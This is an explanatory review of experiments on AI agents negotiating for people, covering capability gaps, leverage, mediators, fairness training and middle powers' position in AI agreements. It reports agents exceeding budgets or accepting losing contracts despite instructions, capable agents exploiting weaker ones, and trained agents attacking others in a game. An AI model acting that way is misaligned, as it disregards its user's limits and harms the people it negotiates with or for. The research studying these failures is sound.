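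The mixed markets isolate the effect of an agent's ability, because the choice of who got the weaker agent was random. Anthropic compared the same people and the same items across the markets.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
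| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The evidence is weakest for the chance of a sale, which has the highest p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good). The average price was about $20, so the better agent was worth roughly 12% or 13% of the price to a buyer or a seller. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

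When Opus agents sold to Haiku agents, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when they sold to other Opus agents. This gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model in the table, so it probably also reflects which items those agents traded. Even the table's estimates may be somewhat too high, because only the models were randomly assigned, not the deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

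Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Deals that seemed unfair to the buyer could have cancelled out deals that seemed unfair to the seller in these averages, but people were also about equally satisfied with the two models' deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

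The participants saw their results from all four markets and still didn't report a clear difference. A real customer would normally see only one result. Theorists recommend policies of refusal to weaker parties, but a party has to recognise a bad offer before it can turn it down.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining gain was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this finding is in some tension with an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in which people's prompts to their agents did affect the results.

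The participants were volunteers from one company, trading cheap goods with colleagues, and the company was testing its own models. Some participants asked their agents to be nice. In a market of strangers or competing firms, more capable agents might have a larger advantage, or people might have better reasons to check the terms.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. They paired nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in every combination, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Each pair negotiated the prices of 50 products at five budgets, for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

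To estimate how much money people lose by using a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and replaced it with a weaker model on one side of the negotiation. They compared prices in the 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | When it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | When it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pays 2.1% more | Receives 14.1% less |
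| Qwen2.5-7B | Pays 2.1% more | Receives 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pays 1.1% more | Receives 6.9% less |

The figures for sellers are changes in the price they received, so they understate the loss of profit. If a shop buys something for 80 and sells it for 100, a 7% lower selling price cuts its profit by 35%, from 20 to 13. The average payment between two strong agents was about $1.4 million, which suggests that a few expensive properties largely determine these percentages.

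The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A consumer with a weak buying agent may therefore lose little on each purchase, though the losses add up over many purchases.

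Weak agents can also accept deals that are worse than no deal, which bargaining theory assumes never happens. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%, although both had instructions to refuse offers above budget. The rate was below 3% for the other OpenAI models and both DeepSeek models. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes sold below cost, most often to buyers with very low budgets.

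Buyer agents with bigger budgets often got worse prices. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest, because agents with plenty of money tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some revealed their budget early, and the seller then asked for more than the retail price. A bigger budget didn't make the deal more urgent for these buyers, so a good negotiator would have had no reason to pay more.

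### More capable agents produce more and take more

Replacing one side's agent with a more capable one can increase the total gain and still leave the other side worse off. Suppose two agents of equal ability split a gain of 100 equally. If a more capable agent replaces one of them, the total may rise to 110, but the new agent may take 65 and leave the other with 45 instead of 50.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found this combination of higher joint gains and greater extraction across more than 30 models. In its three games, up to ten agents allocate items, negotiate a treaty, or decide how to pay for shared projects. The paper measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The rating predicted bargaining results even though it reflects general usefulness more than skill at bargaining.

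To measure extraction, we need to know what a fair result would have been. A Princeton thesis of April 2026 with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, describes an index that compares results with a separate standard for each type of game. For items and treaties, the standard is the Nash bargaining solution. For shared projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which parties pay according to how much they benefit. If a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to one party and 40 to the other, the first should pay 40 and the second 20. If the first persuades the second to pay 30, it has extracted 10.

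The Nash solution gives a party a larger share when it has a better fallback, so anything an agent gets beyond its Nash share comes from something else, such as its ability. The index therefore doesn't count it as exploitation when a party gets a large share because the other has nowhere else to go.

As agents become more capable, their play changes from fair to exploitative, and this change happens within the range of current frontier models. However, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that when the parties' interests conflict strongly, results no longer improve steadily with capability. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably improve its results either.

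Gaps in ability did less harm in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. This seems to conflict with the thesis, which found the strongest signs of exploitation in allocating items and in diplomatic accords. Both could be true if stronger agents take a lot in treaty talks but a wider gap in ability doesn't let them take much more. A party that can refuse to sign a whole treaty might also be harder to exploit than one arguing over individual items, but this is only a guess.

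Preliminary results in the thesis suggest that a capable agent's advantage can persist or even grow when more than two parties negotiate. Capable agents can steer the group towards an obvious-looking agreement or form coalitions. A smaller participant with a less capable agent could therefore face a greater risk of being left out, as well as of getting a poor price.

### Capability, provider and role

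The most detailed evidence on how agents divide the gains comes from a simulated supply chain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A manufacturer can make a product for 30 per unit, and the buyer, a retailer, can sell it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both get nothing. Only the retailer knows whether to expect demand for about 40 units or about 80.

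The three most capable models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus in negotiations with copies of themselves, compared with 91.0% for the three weakest. The weakest models also agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the top group. GPT-4o-mini had by far the highest rate, 36%, even though its instructions were to reject such contracts.

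But the most capable models also took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds instead of 2.75. When Liang and Xu accounted for delay, the top and bottom groups both ended up with about 65% of the possible surplus. How much the extra rounds matter in practice depends on how long each one takes. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, but a negotiation that needs a manager's approval at each step could take weeks.

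Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and found that the stronger model got the larger share of the surplus as either buyer or seller. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, the buyer got 37.9% if it was also GPT-5.2 and 35.2% if it was GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, the buyer got 52.3% if it was GPT-5.2 and 41.9% if it was also GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 did well as a seller partly because it held out for longer.

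Between providers, the ranking depended on the role. The table shows the buyer's share when the providers' top models met.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the most successful buyer against every seller and the least successful seller against every buyer. A firm that used it to negotiate with suppliers might be very satisfied, but the same firm could lose a lot by using it to negotiate with customers.

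Liang and Xu describe Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in matches between different providers, where it averaged a 66.7% share as a buyer. That average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller. Qwen3-Max's average doesn't, because it couldn't buy from itself in these matches. When the two bought from the same sellers, Qwen3-Max got a larger share than Gemini-3-Pro, though the gap was only five to seven points in two of the three cases.

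The models bargained differently. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to respond with prices slightly above cost. The differences between providers remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language doesn't fully explain them. Liang and Xu couldn't tell whether the differences came from the training data, later fine-tuning or something else.

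These results limit what we can conclude from Project Deal. Opus and Haiku come from the same company, and Liang and Xu also found that a better model gets better terms within one company's range. They did not test any Claude models. They also gave all agents in the same role the same basic instructions, so different prompts might change the ranking.

### When the weaker position is visible in the numbers

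Liang and Xu also varied the agents' patience to change their leverage. They told each agent both discount factors, which are lower for less patient agents.

| Who is more patient | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share between identical models |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer (0.9 against 0.4) | 91% | 71% |
| Seller (0.4 against 0.9) | 13% | 40% |

The patient side did better, as theory predicts, but the agents divided the surplus more equally than predicted. The impatient buyer got three times its predicted share. A small firm in a hurry might therefore do better if both sides use these agents than if both negotiate perfectly rationally, although future models may not divide the surplus as equally.

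In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, changing how patient each side was moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, while changing the models moved it by about 17. Leverage mattered more than ability here, but the comparison depends on the patience levels and models the researchers chose. Losing 60% of the gains by waiting one round is an extreme disadvantage, and the two models were much closer in capability than Opus and GPT-3.5 are.

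Across all the negotiations between identical models, Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience. But the four factors they analyzed, which did not include the provider, together explained only 15% of the variation, so patience accounted for about 14% of the total.

Because the agents take their patience from their instructions, a firm could tell its agent to act as if it were more patient than the firm really is. When sellers' real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if their instructions put it at 0.9. But when buyers' real factor was 0.9, five of the nine did better with a lower figure, perhaps because they settled sooner. The other agent always saw the stated figure as a fact, whereas a real opponent might not believe it, or might exaggerate its own patience too.

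### When the weaker position is only described

Other models have failed to use obvious leverage. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini each negotiate the sale of a house with a copy of itself. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In the basic version, with 100 negotiations per model, the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, while people in the same situation settled at $230,000.

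Shah and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to make one or both sides strong or weak. A weak seller had to sell during a recession, and a weak buyer had young children, a cramped apartment and no other house in mind. A strong party had other options and plenty of time. The table gives the median prices in thousands of dollars when the agents also had details of the house and of recent sales nearby.

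| Who is strong or weak | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

The final price depended much more on the model than on either side's bargaining position. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini reached the same price in all four situations. With o4-mini, a desperate seller got almost $9,000 more than a confident one. Only GPT-4.1-mini charged a weak buyer more than a strong one, and its price was the same for weak and strong sellers.

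The prompts probably contributed to this. The price limits never changed, and the instructions gave both strong and weak buyers a target of $225,000. An agent that opened at that price was following the prompt's suggestion, though it could have adapted its later offers. The strong buyer also had no definite rival offer, only a few options "around the same price". Under the outside option principle, such alternatives might not help much, but being in a hurry should still weaken a party.

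It isn't clear why Liang and Xu's agents responded to leverage and Shah and colleagues' agents mostly didn't. Liang and Xu gave their agents exact numbers and a formula, while Shah and colleagues described the pressures in words. Liang and Xu also used larger and newer models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of instructions.

An agent that ignores its own side's weakness may accidentally protect its user, since it won't concede just because the user badly needs a deal. But it may also fail to use a good alternative that the user worked hard to find. A smaller firm that spends money on finding a second supplier would want to know that its agent will use that supplier's offer.

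An agent that knows more than its opponent also won't necessarily get a better deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested negotiations over several issues at once, where an agent can gain by conceding something the other side values in return for something it values more. The agents often worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately, but didn't reliably use them to make such trades. Opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side had more influence on the result.

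### Vetoes and greed in larger groups

Leverage can also come from the rules. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated earlier tests in which six parties negotiated over a project. One party had a veto and made the final proposal. When the researchers instructed that party to be greedy, the group reached fewer good agreements, probably because the greedy party could block any deal until it got a favourable share.

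The same instruction had a different effect on the environmental group, which lacked those powers. When it was greedy, negotiations between agents using GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5-72B produced more deals that at least five of the six parties supported. The other parties may have conceded earlier or built a wider coalition. This is some evidence that a veto makes an agent's greed more damaging to the group, but it doesn't compare agents of different ability.

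*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and AI agents trade in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90 cents, they can both gain by trading it for green chips. Players take turns proposing trades, and each game has nine proposals.

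The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then ran the same games with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a custom Bayesian program. The program estimated the other players' values, updated its estimates after each acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

| Players | Share of the largest possible total gain |
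|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five times as many, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The models also committed their chips too early and couldn't take better offers later. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered, and many of their proposals failed.

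In Qian and colleagues' study, people played only with people and each type of agent played only with its own type, so the table compares how much each group gained in total. It doesn't show how a generous language model would fare against a tougher program, though the results seem to suggest it could do badly, and Qian and colleagues raise that possibility. The Bayesian program might also do worse against people who remember its earlier offers.

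### Which findings depend on older models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released more capable models than the ones in these experiments. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old, though GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are much more recent.

Some early problems have already become less common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini often accepted deals at a loss, but Liang and Xu recorded no such deals when GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro or Qwen3-Max negotiated with copies of themselves, and only three in 1,440 negotiations between different providers' top models. Later results from more than 30 models also contradict the general claim that better models don't negotiate better. Shah and colleagues had reached that conclusion after testing only four small models from one company.

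Better models haven't removed the inequality, because the split depends on the gap in ability between the two agents. If one side upgrades and the other keeps an older or cheaper model, the gap may grow even as both become more reliable. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues that improving models' general capabilities won't be enough to guarantee rational or fair outcomes, and that developers will need to address their negotiation biases directly.

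The exact shares are the results least likely to last, because an update can change how a model bargains. Liang and Xu recommend testing the specific pair of models that will negotiate. That is practical for a large firm that controls both agents or knows which models its suppliers use, but a consumer usually won't know which model is on the other side.

People who negotiate for themselves may increasingly be the less skilled party. The first version of *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested agents on cases from a negotiation course at an elite business school. GPT-5 matched or outperformed students with a semester of negotiation training. Those students were probably better prepared than most customers who will have to negotiate with a company's agent.

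## How can negotiations between AI agents be designed to protect the weaker side?

If people can't tell that their agent has negotiated a poor deal, they can't protect themselves by turning it down. Researchers have proposed protections that designers could build into the rules of a negotiation or into the agents themselves, but each helps with only some kinds of weakness.

### Mediators that act for whoever joins

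A **mediator** is a reliable shared program that agents can authorize to act for them according to a plan fixed in advance (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006). It can't force anyone to take part, but its actions can depend on who joins.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) gives a simple example of a mediator that acts for agents that choose to join it. Two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other gets −5, so both would normally defect. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both join, and defects on behalf of an agent that joins alone. Joining is then never worse than defecting, and it gives an agent 2 instead of 0 if the other joins too. This helps a party that couldn't survive being cheated, because the mediator never cooperates on its behalf with an agent that hasn't joined.

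A second game is unequal because only the second agent can sacrifice its own payoff to help the other. The first agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Second defects | Second cooperates | Second sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| First cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

A mediator that maximised only the agents' total payoff would make the second agent sacrifice itself. That agent can get 1 by staying out and defecting, so it wouldn't join, and both agents would end up with 1. Ivanov and colleagues therefore required the mediator to give each member at least what it would get by staying out. Under this guarantee, the mediator gets the highest total by choosing mutual cooperation half the time and the second agent's sacrifice the other half, which gives the first agent 3.5 on average and the second 1.

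They tested both mediators with programs that learned by trial and error. The second agent joined 0.2% of the time without the guarantee, while both agents joined at least 98% of the time with it. The mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation in about 60% of cases, so the second agent got about 1.2.

Guaranteeing each party at least its outside option protects a weak party from losing by taking part, but it doesn't ensure a fair share. In the mix of outcomes with the highest total, 4.5, the first agent gets the whole surplus. The Nash solution would choose mutual cooperation about 92% of the time and give the agents 2.25 and 1.83, reducing the total to 4.08. A stronger party could therefore gain a lot by deciding what the mediator maximises. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) sets the Nash solution as the goal for negotiations run by AI, with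 the same guarantee for each party.

It could also influence how the mediator treats outsiders. The guarantee only makes joining at least as good as staying out. A mediator that punished outsiders could therefore offer its members less and still meet the guarantee, which would bring back the problem of threats.

Some harshness is useful, though, because it discourages free riders. Suppose three agents can each pay 1 into a fund, which is doubled and shared equally. If all three pay, each gains 1. If only two pay, through a mediator, they gain ⅓ each, while the third agent, which stays out, gains 1⅓. Ivanov and colleagues have the mediator pay only 75% of the time when just two agents have joined. The third agent then gains 1 on average, no more than it would by joining. With ten agents, the average payoff was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 under this kind of mediator, and almost 0 under one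 that ignored the incentive to stay out.

How long members have to stay also matters. In another of their games, mutual cooperation gives one agent −1 and the other 4 in the first round, then 2 each in the second, while mutual defection gives them nothing. If the agents can choose separately for each round, the agent that would lose 1 stays out of the first round. If joining covers both rounds, cooperation gives them 1 and 6 in total, and both nearly always join. A small party that takes a loss first would need to be sure that the second round will happen.

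### Mediators for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mediators with language-model agents in *CoopEval*, and believe they were the first to do so. The agents played four games in which cooperation benefits the group but each agent has an incentive to defect. Each agent proposed a mediator, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to let the winning mediator act for it. In a separate version, the agents proposed contracts that moved payoffs between them depending on their actions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

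| Model | No mechanism | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

All the models did better with a mediator, but the gap between GPT-4o and the best model more than doubled, from 0.28 to 0.63. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a weak agent could rely on a mediator designed by another agent. However, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified using it as the best choice and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A user could avoid this by having the agent use the mediator automatically, but would then have to trust whichever mediator won the vote.

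Contracts produced the largest average payoff. They also let Gemini get more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude was sometimes too generous. These averages are uncertain, especially Claude's result with contracts, because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a mediator or a contract can stabilise any outcome that everybody prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Some of those outcomes are very unequal. Their experiment mainly tests whether mediators help less able agents, and it provides little evidence about parties with poor fallback options.

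### Rules about which agents people can use

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediation should begin earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. Their mediator might be a platform that bans certain tools, pays people to use certain designs, recommends designs or releases information, but it doesn't take over an agent's decisions.

In the first example, two parties negotiate a contract, and each chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool for checking market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards that party. When the tool is allowed, both parties choose the cheap model, the second uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but the first party gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The ban raises the total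 from 7.80 to 8.47, but the first party gets all of the benefit and the second loses 0.05.

These payoffs are invented. The ban helps the weaker side only if the stronger side had the tool, and a small buyer who doesn't know the market might need a price tool most. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can hurt someone who did well without it, and suggest that designers could require it to leave nobody worse off. This ban would fail that test unless the first party compensated the second. A ban also works only where the platform controls the tools, and a party with money may find a way to use them elsewhere.

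In another example, one party has a powerful model and wants the agents to talk freely. The other has a limited open-source model, pays more to process text, and prefers a fixed format. If the agents talk freely, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If they use the fixed format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each gets −2. A mediator could promise the first party a bonus of 6 if it chooses free conversation and the other doesn't. The first party would then always choose free conversation, so the second would choose it too. The mediator would never have to pay the bonus, but the party with the limited model would get 3 instead of the 5 it would get with the fixed format.

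The mediator could instead recommend each format half the time. Neither party would gain by ignoring the recommendation, and each would get 4 on average. Payments could just as easily steer both parties to the fixed format, so the weaker party needs some say over the mediator's goal.

Critics of mediation might argue that markets correct themselves and that badly designed rules discourage innovation. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some interactions don't need a mediator, and call for research on how to recognise the ones that do. They suggest looking for signs such as large differences in information, power or computing ability.

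### Starting from the middle

*Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) proposes that many parties negotiate how fair an AI system should be. They would have to agree on how much its results may differ between groups, how heavily to weigh harm, and how much accuracy to give up. System designers usually decide these things alone, so the proposal is aimed at parties who otherwise have no vote and can't make proposals.

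The **Median-then-Nash** protocol uses the median of the stakeholders' positions to narrow the negotiation, a step called median scoping, and then settles the terms through Nash bargaining. Extreme demands barely affect the median, which makes it useful for this first step. Suppose five stakeholders want to limit the difference between groups to 2, 4, 5, 6 and 20 percentage points. If the last stakeholder asks for 60 instead of 20, the median stays at 5, while the average rises from 7.4 to 15.4.

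The paper compares four protocols in a simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. Median-then-Nash reached agreement in every round, while a unanimity rule never did. Median-then-Nash also scored 4.06 for social welfare, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

Social welfare here means the total satisfaction of the stakeholders in the negotiation. It counts people affected by the system, such as loan applicants, only if they are represented in the negotiation. The total also doesn't show how satisfied the least satisfied stakeholder was. Nash's rule protects parties that would otherwise gain very little, so its lower total doesn't necessarily mean that those parties did worse under it.

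A median protects a weak party from one opponent with an extreme position, but not from a majority. If 12 of the 20 stakeholders want the same loose limit, the median is their limit, however badly it affects the other eight. A large company could therefore get the limit it wants by bringing in enough allies. Outsiders can easily check the first stage, but they would also need to check which stakeholders are included and why.

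### Fairness rewards for unequal agents

Developers can also train agents to favor fair outcomes. One common method, inequity aversion, subtracts one penalty from an agent's training reward when other agents have earned more than it has, and another when they have earned less. Another method, social value orientation, gives the agent a target ratio between its own rewards and those of the others.

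Both methods assume that agents who behave equally well will earn the same. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when they don't. Suppose one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and the partner serves three. Comparing only the years served suggests that the partner did better, even though the partner was betrayed.

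Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's result on a scale from its own worst outcome to its own best. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who betrays a silent partner scores 1 and the partner scores 0. If both stay silent, each scores 0.67. During training, the scale runs from the lowest to the highest smoothed reward the agent has received so far.

Another change lets agents with more influence on the environment have a stronger incentive to consider others. A further change means agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at all times, because they can rely on the agents they can see and on what those agents pass on.

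One test game is Harvest, in which ten agents pick apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. In one version, five agents got a reward of 1.5 for each apple and the other five got 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low-reward agents learned to target the high-reward agents with the beam, because this narrowed the reward gap. With the revised methods, both groups cooperated more and these attacks disappeared.

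In a second game, Coins, two agents could each take the other's coins. When their rewards were unequal, both agents learned to collect only their own coins under the revised version of inequity aversion, and they learned this faster than under the original. The revised methods also helped when agents differed in ability, such as when half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam.

The revised methods make cooperation easier but leave the agents' rewards unequal, with a low-reward agent still getting a third as much per apple. The methods resemble the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which compares each party's gain with the most it could have gained. If a stronger party has limited what a weaker one can achieve, judging each against its own maximum could hide that harm. The researchers also set each agent's extra incentive by hand, so in practice someone would have to decide which parties owe more to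 the others.

The biggest obstacle is that firms training their own agents can leave out the fairness reward. Even if both sides include one, they may choose different ideas of fairness, and Stastny and colleagues found that agents trained on different ideas of fairness had trouble cooperating. Alternatively, a third party could pay agents to behave fairly. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) reports that simple contracts of this kind made results fairer among unequal agents without lowering total welfare. Those experiments also used simple environments, and the paper leaves the problem of agents trying to game the contracts to future work.

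*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training can't reliably secure fair terms, so software should enforce them when it generates an agreement. The evidence it cites is mixed. In one study, training agents to maximise their own reward made the results lopsided, but in another, a different training programme made them nearly equal again. This suggests the results depend on how developers train the agents. A weaker party usually can't check that training, but it could more easily check the terms of a particular deal.

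### Disclosure and equal agents

A platform could tell people which model negotiates for them. This might help people with less able agents, who may not otherwise notice their disadvantage. Participants in Anthropic's marketplace experiment rated the weaker model's deals as highly as the stronger one's. None of the experiments covered here tested whether people get better deals when they are told in advance which model represents them, though such a study may exist.

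Disclosing the name of an agent's model might not be enough to protect the weaker side. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max was the best buyer and the worst seller among the top models they tested, so users would need to know how a model performs in their role. A stronger party could also name its model without revealing its instructions, tools or private data. Telling the other side which model an agent uses is riskier than telling the agent's own user, because a seller who knows that it faces a weak agent might push harder.

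Giving both sides the same model would remove the ability gap, but not the other sources of weakness. When Liang and Xu paired models with copies of themselves, the split was often very unequal, and the more patient side did better. Neither their experiment nor Anthropic's tested whether requiring equal agents makes deals fairer.

Even under a rule that both sides use the same model, a stronger party could add better tools. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, the price-checking tool left the first party 0.72 worse off even though both sides used the cheap model. If a platform equalises the models, it would make more sense to upgrade the weaker side's than to restrict the stronger side's, since more capable agents tend to increase the joint gain.

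### Guaranteed minimum payoffs

A guaranteed minimum helps a party with a poor fallback, no matter why the fallback is poor. *Paid with Models* (2024) shows how this could work when several parties train a model together. A coordinator decides how much each party contributes and how good a model it gets in return. Normally the coordinator only has to leave each party as well off as if it had trained a model alone. The paper adds a minimum surplus above that level.

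Suppose a shared model is worth 100 to a small laboratory, which could get 40 by working alone and loses 5 for each unit of data it contributes. Without a guaranteed minimum gain, the coordinator can ask for up to 12 units, which leaves the laboratory with 40, no better off than working alone. If the laboratory must gain at least 10, the coordinator can ask for only 10 units. The guarantee has the same effect as raising the laboratory's fallback from 40 to 50, but the shared model may be less accurate with less data.

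This result is theoretical and assumes the coordinator knows every party's costs and values. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator comes closest to a test, but it guaranteed each member only what it would get by staying out, with no extra surplus. None of the experiments covered here tested a guaranteed share of the surplus between agents built on language models.

A user can set a simpler minimum for their own agent, and a separate program could check the final terms and block any deal below it. Telling the agent to refuse bad deals isn't enough, since GPT-4o-mini agreed to many loss-making contracts despite such an instruction. The separate check would prevent losses, but the other side could still take almost all of the surplus.

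A higher minimum is harder to enforce. If it is too high, the stronger parties may go ahead without the weaker one, as A and B would if C had to get more than 20. A stronger party could also understate the surplus, or pay a minimum price and then recover the money through late payment, extra fees or rights over the weaker party's data.

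## What bargaining power do smaller states and companies have in agreements on AI?

Nobody can require the United States or China to sign an agreement on AI in the way that a platform can require AI agents to use a mediator. The bargaining power of smaller states and companies therefore depends on what the large ones need from them and on how well they could manage without a deal. At present most would manage badly, because the best AI systems come from a few American and Chinese companies.

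### The size of the gap

Much of the debate is about **middle powers**, such as Japan, Canada and Brazil. A Carnegie Endowment paper uses a definition from Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister. He defines middle powers as states that can't impose their preferences on the world, or even on their own region, but unlike minor powers have enough diplomatic and other resources to influence particular issues.

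Smaller states and companies can't match the superpowers' spending. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs. Five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union is offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven large AI data centres, and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Together, these two sums are about 5% of what the five companies may spend in 2026.

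Countries that spend more on AI at home may still depend on foreign suppliers. A Japanese project called Noetra has 44 investors and is developing AI models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so American export rules will still affect it.

Access can also disappear suddenly. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities* treats this as a warning to India against relying too heavily on American systems.

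### What the large powers need from others

Some middle powers control parts of the AI chip supply chain that the superpowers can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, along with the American firm Micron, dominate the market for the memory those chips need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that if China, the United States and their close allies worked together, no other country could realistically produce up-to-date AI hardware.

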